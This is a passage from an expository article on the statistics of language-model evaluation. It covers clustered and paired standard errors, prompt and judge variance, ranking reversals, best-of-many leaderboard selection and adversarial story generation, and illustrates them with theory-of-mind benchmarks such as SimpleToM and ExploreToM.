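The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but Yi's fourteen questions come from only seven stories, each with two versions that swap the right answer. If a model that fails one version always fails the other, the test has only seven independent observations, and Yi's margin grows from 26 points to 37.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in groups:

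SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions about the same story. A pair increases the standard error if both answers are right or both are wrong, and reduces it if one is right and the other wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which makes DROP about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so researchers have to measure the effect for each benchmark.

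If every story has m questions and the answers to any two of them have a correlation of r, the result is approximately

SE_clustered ≈ SE × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

ToMBench has 100 false-belief stories with six questions each. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points if all 600 answers are independent. It rises to 2.3 points if answers about the same story have a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.0 points if the six answers about a story are always all right or all wrong.

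Clustering can also make a score more precise. Every SimpleToM story has an awareness question, which GPT-4o usually gets right, and a judgement question, which it usually gets wrong. Its average over all three question types is 53.5%, with an ordinary standard error of 0.9 points. If the answers are otherwise independent, the clustered standard error is about 0.6 points.

Repeated answers to the same question form a cluster too. In the SCALPEL experiment, GPT-4's 20.4% on transparent containers comes from twenty answers to each of fourteen stories. Treating all 280 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 4.7 points. If GPT-4 always gave the same answer to a given story, the margin would be 21 points. The rise to 89.6% after the recognition sentence is convincing under either assumption. The 13-point difference between the story in which Anna looks at the container and the one in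 which she recognises the label is less certain. Both versions use the same fourteen stories, however, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate margins suggest. The clustered formula would not resolve this uncertainty, because Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the choice of stories should count as a source of uncertainty depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST (AI 800-3), distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on all the questions similar to those in the test.

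Suppose a model has a probability x of answering a given question correctly, and x varies from question to question. If the researcher collects K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

for benchmark accuracy: E[x(1 − x)]/(nK)

for generalized accuracy: Var(x)/n + E[x(1 − x)]/(nK)

where E means the average over questions. The shared term comes from randomness in the model's answers, and the extra term comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] is 1/6. With 1,000 questions, the standard errors are:

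| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 0.9 points |

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so a single run measures benchmark accuracy almost exactly. But it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about generalized accuracy. In Miller's example, every question becomes either always right or always wrong, which triples Var(x) to 1/4. The standard error is 1.6 points again, and collecting more answers to each question no longer reduces it.

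A claim about social reasoning needs generalized accuracy. Whether GPT-5 understands what Mary knows about one can of crisps matters little unless it also indicates how GPT-5 handles other people who lack a piece of information. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower claims, such as that a model has a particular weakness or that an update changed its answers to the same questions. For example, GPT-4's 0% on unexpected-transfer stories with transparent containers is good evidence of a weakness, even if different stories would have given a somewhat higher score.

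Generalized accuracy is also limited to questions similar to those in the test. A narrow interval for SimpleToM's two-sentence stories does not show how well the model would follow a conversation or persuade a stranger.

Papers often report intervals that measure the narrower kind of uncertainty without making this clear. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI agents, report only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

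### The mixed-model method

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form,

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − d

where P is the probability that a language model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve from the answers. Averaging P over the whole curve, and not just over the questions in the test, gives the generalized accuracy.

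Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates were similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The gain in precision depends on the method's assumptions, some of which are doubtful for social tests. A single bell curve fits poorly if a model gets one group of stories nearly always right and another nearly always wrong. A single difficulty for each question also fits poorly if different questions are hard for different models, as when transparent containers lowered Mixtral's score and raised Vicuna's. More complex mixed models can allow for such differences, but they need more data.

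The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One task involves answering questions about simple tables of data, and the other involves judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each question more consistently on the table task, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore do more to improve the precision of the generalized accuracy estimate on the table task, and repeating questions would do more on the logic task.

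### Variance from the prompt

All these calculations treat the prompt as fixed. Messing's framework, total evaluation error, treats it as another thing the researcher happened to choose, like the stories. The framework divides the variance of a score into variance components, each from one source. With N items and V prompts, and leaving out judges, temperature and repeated answers, the formula becomes

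Var(score) = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_item×prompt/(NV)

The first component is the variation between items, and the second is the variation in average accuracy between equally suitable prompts. The third, the interaction, arises because a prompt makes some items easier and others harder. If rewording a prompt changes many individual answers but barely changes the average, most of the variation is in the interaction, which shrinks as the test gets longer.

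The prompt component, σ²_prompt/V, doesn't contain N, so a researcher who uses only one prompt can't reduce it by adding items. Adding items can make the reported interval less reliable. Messing had three language models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, using five prompts. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably reliable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The larger sample had narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and prompt.

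*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found a similar error when a single judge grades each answer on a scale, and adding more items can't remove it. The error almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers, but this introduced a bias towards the answer shown first.

An invented example shows how the components add up. Suppose the variance between items about the same everyday situation is 0.16, which is what right-or-wrong answers give at 80% accuracy. Average accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and there is no interaction. With 1,000 items and one prompt,

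SE = √(0.16/1,000 + 0.03²/1) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

The next table shows the result for other designs. In the last row, the items come from ten everyday situations, which the researcher treats as a sample from a much larger set. The model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across situations, which adds 0.08²/10 to the variance.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one prompt | 3.3 points |
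| 10,000 items, one prompt | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 items, ten prompts | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 items, ten prompts, ten situations treated as a sample | 3.0 points |

Adding 9,000 items improves the estimate by only 0.3 points, while adding nine prompts halves the error. But if the score is meant to apply to everyday situations beyond those tested, most of that improvement disappears, and the best way to reduce the error is to add situations.

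### When content types are a sample

Economists face a similar choice when their data come from particular schools or states. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the data alone can't determine the right choice. For a simple average, the choice depends mainly on whether the population of interest contains groups missing from the sample.

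If a claim is only about SimpleToM's ten situations, variation between them adds nothing to the standard error, though it is still worth reporting. A claim about everyday life also covers families, classrooms and arguments between neighbours, so the ten situations are then a sample and the variation between them does add to the standard error. It is harder to decide whether the kinds of mental state tested are a complete set or a sample. A researcher who defines theory of mind as reasoning about beliefs, desires, emotions and a few other states can reasonably treat that list as complete, but the stories used to test each state are still a sample.

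In an intermediate case, the ten situations in the invented example might be a random half of only twenty. Their contribution to the variance would then be half as large, and the standard error would be 2.4 points instead of 3.0. The usual correction for clustering assumes that the sample contains only a small fraction of all the groups, so it would overstate the uncertainty here.

Benchmark designers seldom choose situations at random, so even the full correction is an approximation. Gu and colleagues, for example, chose situations in which somebody could plausibly be unaware of something important. A formula based on random sampling can't show how far the results apply to situations the designers would never have chosen.

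The invented standard deviation of 8 points may be too high or too low for a real test. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model scored between 66.6% and 70.5% across story themes that included an apartment and Andersen's fairy tales, so the standard deviation between themes can't be much more than 2 points. Scores differ far more between SimpleToM's situations. If GPT-4o's behaviour score was 95% for healthcare products and about 44% elsewhere, the standard deviation is at least 16 points. Treating the ten situations as a sample would then raise the margin on its overall behaviour score from 2.9 points to at least 10.

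### How much of the variance comes from prompts

Messing measured these components on MMLU, the set of exam questions, using 200 questions, four prompts and three models. Differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score, and differences between categories for another 7.7%. Questions that were harder for some models than for others added 10.5%, and the choice of models added 6.7%. All the prompt terms together added only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

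This is consistent with the finding by Romanou and colleagues that changes to the prompt explained about half of the variance for most open models. They measured variance in individual answers, while Messing's percentages describe an average in which many changed answers cancel out. The percentages also depend on the number of prompts and questions. Messing's 2.7% is for an average over four prompts. With one prompt and the same variance components, the share would be about 10%, and it would rise further with more questions because the variance from questions would shrink.

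The result also depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding the prompt is sensible if the aim is to measure knowledge, but a researcher who used only that prompt and didn't read the responses would have reported a badly misleading score.

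The low figure may not apply to social tests. An exam question usually has one clear reading, while a question about whether Mary's behaviour was "reasonable" has at least two, and a small change in the instructions could favour either. Social tests also often use few stories, and some need a judge. On AILuminate, a test of whether models' responses are safe, Messing found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between them about particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. OmniToM's belief lists probably have the same problem, since replacing the judge changed the scores so much.

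However, the largest prompt effects on social tests are not evidence of a large prompt component. Messing's framework requires prompts to keep the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning the same. Telling GPT-4o to consider what each person is aware of greatly raised its judgement score on SimpleToM, but that instruction changes the task. Few studies of social reasoning have compared prompts that meet Messing's standard.

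Prompts may also matter less for newer models. De Haan and colleagues report that reasoning models were consistently more robust than other models to changes in prompts and stories, though their own new tests used only a few stories. To measure the prompt component for a social benchmark, a researcher would need to run the same items under several equivalent prompts.

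## When differences between models can be trusted

Biased scores can still rank models correctly. If a badly worded prompt lowers every model's score by five points, the gaps between the scores are still right. Rankings go wrong when the same change affects some models' scores more than others'.

A change to a test can reverse the ranking of two models if it improves the trailing model's score relative to the leader's by more than the original gap. On OmniToM, for example, Gemma 3 27B trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.6 points but overtook it when the reference lists changed, because it gained 4.0 points more than Gemini. Edits to false-belief stories changed the gap between some models much more. Mixtral led Vicuna by 66 points on unedited stories and trailed it by 62 when the containers were transparent, though each score is based on at most fourteen questions.

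### How the content mix can reverse a ranking

A ranking can change even if every model gives exactly the same answers, because the average depends on how much each type of question counts. The difference between two models' scores is

D = Σ w_c (p_Ac − p_Bc)

where w_c is the weight of type c, and p_Ac and p_Bc are the models' accuracies on it. If A is more accurate on every type, every term is positive and no choice of weights can put B ahead. If each model is better at something, some weights favour A and others favour B.

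To find where the lead changes hands, give one type a weight of w and let the other types share the rest in fixed proportions. If A trails by t points on that type and leads by an average of r points on the others, then

D = (1 − w)r − wt

and A leads when w is less than r/(r + t).

SimpleToM asks about awareness, behaviour and judgement for every story. Two models are very close to this point in the accuracies that Gu and colleagues report on it.

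| Question type | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 96.6% | 88.1% | 8.5 |
| Behaviour | 63.0% | 38.5% | 24.5 |
| Judgement | 19.5% | 54.6% | −35.1 |
| Average | 59.7% | 60.4% | −0.7 |

GPT-4 leads by an average of 16.5 points on awareness and behaviour but trails by 35.1 on judgement. If awareness and behaviour have equal weight, GPT-4 leads overall when judgement counts for less than 16.5/(16.5 + 35.1), or about 32%, of the score. Judgement counts for 33% of the benchmark score, so GPT-4 trails slightly. If judgement counted for 25%, GPT-4 would lead by 3.6 points, and at 50% it would trail by 9.3.

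Llama's higher average is poor evidence of better social reasoning. Its 54.6% on judgement is close to chance, while GPT-4, at 19.5%, is systematically wrong. If Llama had scored 50% on judgement, its average would have been 58.9% and GPT-4 would have come out ahead. Someone who had to use one of the models to judge people's conduct might still prefer a guess to an answer that is usually wrong. But GPT-4 is clearly the better choice for predicting what people know or will do.

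Some other rankings on SimpleToM are harder to reverse by changing the weights. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on all three question types, so it ranks higher under any weighting. GPT-5 could overtake o1-preview only if awareness questions made up more than 87% of the score. The order of the top two models is much less secure. o1-preview averaged 79.7% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.0%, but R1 would lead if behaviour questions made up less than 28% of the score.

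Chance also limits what we can conclude from the averages. The averages for GPT-4 and Llama each have a 95% margin of error of 1.6 points, so their intervals overlap almost completely. The 32% threshold is uncertain too. If the errors on the three question types are independent, it could plausibly be from about 28% to 36%, which includes the benchmark's own 33%.

However, the models clearly have opposite strengths. Gu and colleagues resampled the stories 10,000 times and compared each model's accuracy on different questions about the same stories. Llama scored 12 to 20 points higher on judgement than on behaviour, while GPT-4 scored 40 to 47 points lower on judgement.

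### Comparing models on the same questions

Two intervals can overlap even when one model is reliably better. Intervals of ±1.6 points stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 3.2 points apart. But chance is unlikely to push one score to the top of its interval and the other to the bottom at the same time. For scores from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is

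SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

which gives a margin of 2.3 points here.

Even this margin is usually too wide if both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a test with many of them lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap. A paired comparison takes this into account by calculating the difference on each question and then averaging. Miller gives the result as

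SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 SE_A SE_B ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions.

When answers are marked right or wrong, the difference between two models' scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose A scores 80% and B 77% on 1,000 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is 3.6 points, so A's 3-point lead could be chance. Comparing the models question by question gives a different margin. If A alone is right on 6% of the questions and B alone on 3%, the margin is 1.9 points and the lead is convincing. If the shares are 14% and 11%, the margin is 3.1 points and the lead could still be chance. Both cases produce the same published averages, so a reader needs the answers to individual questions to tell them apart.

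*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that, on many tests, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's score, so a reader who has only the published scores can use one model's standard error as a rough guide to the standard error of the difference.

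Comparing the two models question by question would not make Llama's lead over GPT-4 convincing. Their accuracies differ by 8.5, 24.5 and 35.1 points on the three question types, so they must have given different answers to at least 23% of the questions. If the questions are independent, the margin of error for this paired comparison is at least 1.6 points, more than twice the lead.

The number of tests a model wins doesn't show whether its leads are larger than chance would explain. In Miller's invented example, a model called Galleon beats one called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on one test and loses by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. Dreadnought wins more tests, but only Galleon's lead is too large to be explained by chance.

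Comparing many models also makes some pairs appear to differ by chance. The 21 models on SimpleToM form 210 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about ten pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models at once with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether any of them differ. With two models, it gives the same result as Miller's test.

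Models next to each other in a ranking often have scores too close to show which is better. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. They found statistical support for the order of only three pairs, even after allowing for the correlation between models on the same questions. The median gap between neighbours was 0.17 standard errors.

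The weights also affect how much an average varies by chance. In one set of models that Yang and Chen studied, a mathematics test contributed 91% of the variance in an equally weighted average of two tests because it had only 9% of the questions. Similarly, ToMBench gives its 100 persuasion questions the same total weight as its 600 false-belief questions, so persuasion contributes six times as much variance if the answers are independent and equally variable.

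### The smallest difference a test can detect

Researchers can calculate in advance how small a difference a test could detect. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the true difference between the models and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Miller's example, with V equal to 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. The variance for GPT-4 and Llama is at least 0.23, so detecting a true difference of 0.7 points would take more than 36,000 questions, over ten times as many as SimpleToM has.

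Adding questions doesn't help with every source of error, though. Anand measured the smallest detectable differences on tests in which a language model grades each answer from 0 to 5. The study covered 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and a panel of nine judges. Leaving out some smaller terms, the error variance of a system's score relative to the others is

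σ²_system×item / number of items + σ²_system×judge / number of judges

and the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 times the square root of twice this variance.

A judge's general strictness doesn't appear in the formula, because it lowers every system's score equally. The system-by-judge term covers a judge's tendency to favour particular systems. More items can't reduce this term, because a judge that scores one model's style of answer too highly will do the same on the new items. The table shows the minimum detectable differences with one judge and one run.

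| Test | With 30 items | With its usual number of items |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 (805 items) |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.54 (80 items) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.61 (500 items) |
| Anand's own set | 1.24 | 1.24 (30 items) |

Going from 30 to 500 items on Arena-Hard lowers the smallest detectable difference by only 0.1 points. Anand also collected 60 published improvements on graded tests, and their median was 0.28 points after conversion to the same scale. All 17 of the improvements on MT-Bench were too small for it to detect. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, which probably makes the detectable differences somewhat too large. Anand's definition of a detectable difference is also more lenient than Miller's because it doesn't require an 80% chance of detection.

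These figures don't apply to SimpleToM, which uses an answer key instead of a judge. They also don't apply directly to OmniToM's belief lists, which are scored on another scale, but the same kind of error can occur there. The two Mistral models swapped places under a different judge.

### Rankings under different prompts

Prompts can also favour particular models. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They used eleven tasks, with about forty suitable prompts for each. When they gave one model its best prompts and the others their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which normally came last.

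That result is an upper limit, because a developer can't normally choose competitors' prompts. When the rivals kept their default prompts, the changes were smaller. For instance, bge-large rose from fifth place to third. The models were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

Results from a benchmark for the German public sector are more reassuring, because scores varied much less between prompts than between models. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents under three prompts of increasing detail. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

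Even so, individual models moved by up to seven places. The average Kendall's τ between rankings was 0.683 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones), so changing the prompt reversed the order of about 16% of pairs of models. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, where scores were close together, and the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart.

The 14% also depends on which models Dalerci and colleagues chose. These ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so we would expect large differences in quality. Among leading models with similar scores, the same variation of 0.034 could be larger than any difference between them. The German and embedding studies are therefore compatible. A large gap between models usually remains after an ordinary change of prompt, but a small one may not, especially if somebody chooses the prompts to favour one model.

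Neither study tests social reasoning, but SimpleToM provides a small check. Gu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five personas, including a lawyer and a factory worker. With and without personas, GPT-4o scored between 15.3% and 17.2% on judgement, and Claude scored between 23.4% and 32.0%. On behaviour, GPT-4o's highest score was 55.8% and Claude's lowest was 65.8%. Claude would therefore have led on both types of question whichever persona each model was given. This is encouraging, but it covers only two models whose scores were already far apart.

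### Comparisons that mislead

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. On SimpleToM, Chung and colleagues' average for GPT-5.6-Luna is 18 points below Gu and colleagues' average for the older GPT-5, but even for the same model, GPT-3.5, the two studies' results differ by 31 points. Adjusting Luna's score by 31 points wouldn't make it comparable, because the difference between the studies may not affect every model equally.

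Two papers may use different samples of questions even if their format and scoring are the same. Wang compares this to students who take an exam in different years. The student with the higher mark may have had easier questions, so the same gap on a single exam would be better evidence of a difference in ability.

Giving models different prompts can greatly distort a comparison between them. With no extra instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on SimpleToM's judgement questions by 24.9% to 15.3%. When both were told to reason step by step about what each person was aware of, GPT-4o won by 86.7% to 77.8%. Giving this instruction only to GPT-4o would put it 62 points ahead.

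Choosing the best prompt for each model can be fair if the aim is to compare what the models can do with careful prompting. But each model should then be tested with the same number of prompts, and the final scores should come from questions that weren't used to choose the prompts. Otherwise a developer who tries more prompts gains an advantage, perhaps without intending to. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most of the embedding models' published scores were above the median score across the prompts they tried.

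Comparisons with people can be misleading in a similar way if people answer only the original questions. If people score 95% on a set of original stories and a model scores 70% on edited versions, the gap appears to be 25 points. But if people would score only 80% on the edited versions, the real gap is 10 points, and the other 15 arise because the edits are harder for everyone. This concern is realistic because the people tested by Strachan and colleagues failed half of the edits to false-belief stories.

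The error can also favour the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.5% on judgement when it was given a specific instruction and reminded of its own answer about awareness. It would be unfair to compare that score with the scores of people who answered the plain question without this help.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

A comparison can also mislead when some results go unpublished. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

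Choosing the highest score favours lucky versions as well as good ones. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points, so chance can easily produce a gap this size. A company that published only the higher rating would still have gained four places.

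If K versions are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain from publishing the best one is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where each Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. For 27 versions, the first factor is about 2.0. The standard error of GPT-4's average on SimpleToM is 0.8 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 1.6 points. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the gain. With a correlation of 0.46 between their scores, a value that Yang and Chen measured for one family of models on other tests, it would be about 1.2 points. That is still more than the gap between GPT-4 and Llama.

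Collecting more data reduces this advantage only if it reduces the error that produces the advantage. With a median of 163 matches per model, Messing estimated the gain from 27 attempts on Chatbot Arena at 45 rating points with human voters and 56 with a single language-model judge and prompt. With 3,464 votes per model, the projected gain fell to 10 points for human voters but only to 41 for the single judge. Averaging over three judges and five prompts brought it down to 7. A researcher who tries several judges or prompts and reports the most favourable result gets the same kind of advantage without training any extra models.

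Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a company tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many versions a company could have tried before a published lead would no longer be supported, under different assumptions about how similar the versions were. One of the three supported leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard would no longer be supported if the developer had chosen the model from just three versions.

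## Designing and reporting tests that show the spread

A reader can't tell from one published score whether a company picked it from 27 attempts or how much it would change under another prompt. Evaluators can show both by publishing more of their measurements. But they have to vary the stories' topic and difficulty separately before testing any model, because no later analysis can separate the effects of the two if they always changed together.

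### Writing and checking the stories

A minimal pair needs a control, since any edit makes a familiar story less familiar. For each original story, a researcher can write one version with a changed fact that reverses the answer, and a control version with an edit of similar length that doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals, 82% on the controls and 50% on the stories with a changed fact. Rewording accounts for 8 points of the 40-point drop, and the changed fact accounts for the other 32. SCALPEL's controls used the same logic. This design triples the number of stories, and each further explanation to be ruled out needs another control.

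A researcher can compare topics fairly by writing stories for every combination of belief structure and topic. For example, four structures (such as a moved object or a misleading label) and ten everyday topics, with ten stories for each combination, make 400 stories. Every topic then has the same mix of structures, so a hard structure can't make one topic look harder than the others.

Equivalent content is easier to find than it might seem, because many events have the same effect on what people know. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate. Both change something visible, so anyone in the room learns of it. Poisoning the apple changes something invisible. Some combinations will still be awkward, such as a scar under clothing in a story about transparent containers, and are better left out. The grid doesn't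 equalise vocabulary or how much a reader's general knowledge helps.

People should then answer the questions for every version without seeing the answer key, because rewriting a story can make its key wrong. When Sclar and colleagues checked 100 questions about bare lists of events, human answers matched the key 99% of the time. On another 100 questions, asked after a language model had turned such lists into natural prose, they matched 89% of the time. Checking 400 stories in three versions, with three readers per version, takes 3,600 readings.

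### ExploreToM's search for hard stories

Newly generated stories are less likely to be in a model's training text, but random ones make poor tests. Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from ToMi's three actions: entering a room, leaving it and moving an object. In at least 78% of them, no question's answer depended on whose beliefs it asked about. Their program, ExploreToM, instead searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong.

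A language model first proposes a setting, with people, rooms, objects and containers that plausibly go together. A program has a list of actions, such as moving an apple or telling somebody something in private, with rules for when each action is possible and who learns what from it. A character can also watch in secret or miss something while looking at a phone. The program uses these rules to write the questions and work out the answers, without using a language model.

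The search builds each plot three actions at a time. After each addition, the target model answers questions about the story so far, and the program calculates a cost for the unfinished story s:

f(s) = g(s) + 0.1 × (1 − c(s))

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy, and c(s) is the share of 50 random continuations that would meet the researcher's requirements, such as exactly three people and two rooms. The search extends the stories with the lowest cost first. A story with 60% accuracy and 80% suitable continuations has a cost of 0.62, while one with 50% accuracy and 10% suitable continuations has a cost of 0.59, so the search extends the second story first. Each search can test 50 unfinished stories, and a plot has at most 15 actions. A language model can then rewrite the plot as prose, one action at a time.

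The search found stories so hard that Llama 3.1 70B scored 0% and GPT-4o 9% on their worst story sets. However, these are the lowest of each model's 18 results, one for each set of permitted actions. On stories about private conversations, the same models scored up to 75% and 77%.

The low scores also came largely from difficulty in keeping track of events, not only from failures of theory of mind. GPT-4o answered only 37% of questions correctly when everyone in the story would have given the same answer, compared with 58% when the answer depended on whose beliefs the question was about.

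Choosing stories because one model fails them can distort comparisons with other models. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 questions from each model's set of hard stories.

| Model used to choose the stories | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4o's lead over Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 68% | 32% | 11 points |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% | 1 point |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 74% | 30% | 6 points |

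An extreme case shows why this happens. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. On a test of only the questions the first model failed, that model would score 0% and the second would score 70%, although they are equally accurate overall.

The same bias affects comparisons between wordings. Llama's accuracy rose by 12 points, to 61%, when prose replaced the bare lists of events. Sclar and colleagues say this is partly because the prose makes mental states more explicit. But the search had chosen the stories because Llama failed on the original wording, so almost any new wording would probably have raised its score.

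One remedy is to choose stories using a model outside the comparison, as in the Mixtral row, though that model may still share more weaknesses with one competitor than with the other. Another is to take equal numbers of stories from each competitor's set, which here also gives GPT-4o a lead of 6 points. Selecting stories by their own properties is safer, for example by keeping questions whose answer depends on which character's beliefs they ask about. This makes the test only slightly easier if the alternative adds little difficulty, and the search itself made stories just 2 points harder for Llama than generating stories at random and keeping the hardest.

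Once a story generator is public, models can also be trained on its output, so new stories from it may no longer be unfamiliar to them. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 79,700 examples from ExploreToM, its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi but stayed below 1% on FANToM. The model may have learned the kind of plot that ToMi and ExploreToM share.

### Estimating the spread from fewer model calls

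Running every question under 100 prompts costs 100 times as much as using one prompt. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, describe a cheaper method called PromptEval, which estimates the score under every prompt from a small share of those calls. In its simplest version, the probability that a model answers question j correctly under prompt i is

P_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

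where θ_i measures how well the prompt works and β_j how hard the question is.

PromptEval chooses pairs of prompts and questions so that each prompt and each question comes up about equally often. It runs only those pairs and uses the answers to estimate θ and β. The estimated score for a prompt then combines the real answers with predictions for the questions it skipped:

Ŝ_i = (number of observed correct answers + sum of P_ij over skipped questions) / J

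where J is the total number of questions. Sorting the estimates for all the prompts gives the median, the extremes and everything between. More advanced versions also use features of each prompt, such as its line breaks or a numerical summary of its wording, so that results for one prompt help to predict results for similar ones.

Simply averaging each prompt's answers would not work with so few answers. If 200 calls cover 100 prompts, each prompt has two answers, so its average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The model would look extremely sensitive to the prompt even if it made no difference.

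Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU and two other benchmarks with budgets of 200 to 1,600 calls per task. On MMLU, 200 calls are about 0.9% of the full grid. They sorted the true and estimated scores and measured the average gap between them:

error = (1/I) Σ |S₍ᵢ₎ − Ŝ₍ᵢ₎|

where I is the number of prompts and S₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score. PromptEval generally had a much smaller error than simple averages. With most versions, 200 calls were enough to estimate the median accurately, but the highest and lowest scores usually needed more. Overall, the method gave accurate estimates for the cost of two to four ordinary runs. Its advantage shrank when the researchers kept only a fifth of the prompts, so an evaluator with ten prompts may do better to run them all.

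The formula gives each prompt a single effect, so it can't represent a prompt that raises scores on awareness questions but lowers them on judgement questions. Researchers should therefore apply it separately to each type of question. The MMLU results also support this. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the 15 models' scores changed relatively little between prompts, but within a single subject, most models' scores differed by about 10 points between the best and worst prompts.

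The gap between the best and worst prompts also grows with the number of prompts. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gap is 4.7 points with five prompts, 6.2 with ten and 10.0 with a hundred. Papers that report this gap should therefore also give the number of prompts, and preferably the standard deviation. The variance components help researchers decide how many prompts to run.

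Changing a judge model's prompt can also change how it ranks other models. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its instructions for judging four models of similar ability, and the ranking changed in 36% of the versions.

### Choosing a summary

Researchers can summarise a model's scores across prompts in several ways, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions under five prompts.

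| | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
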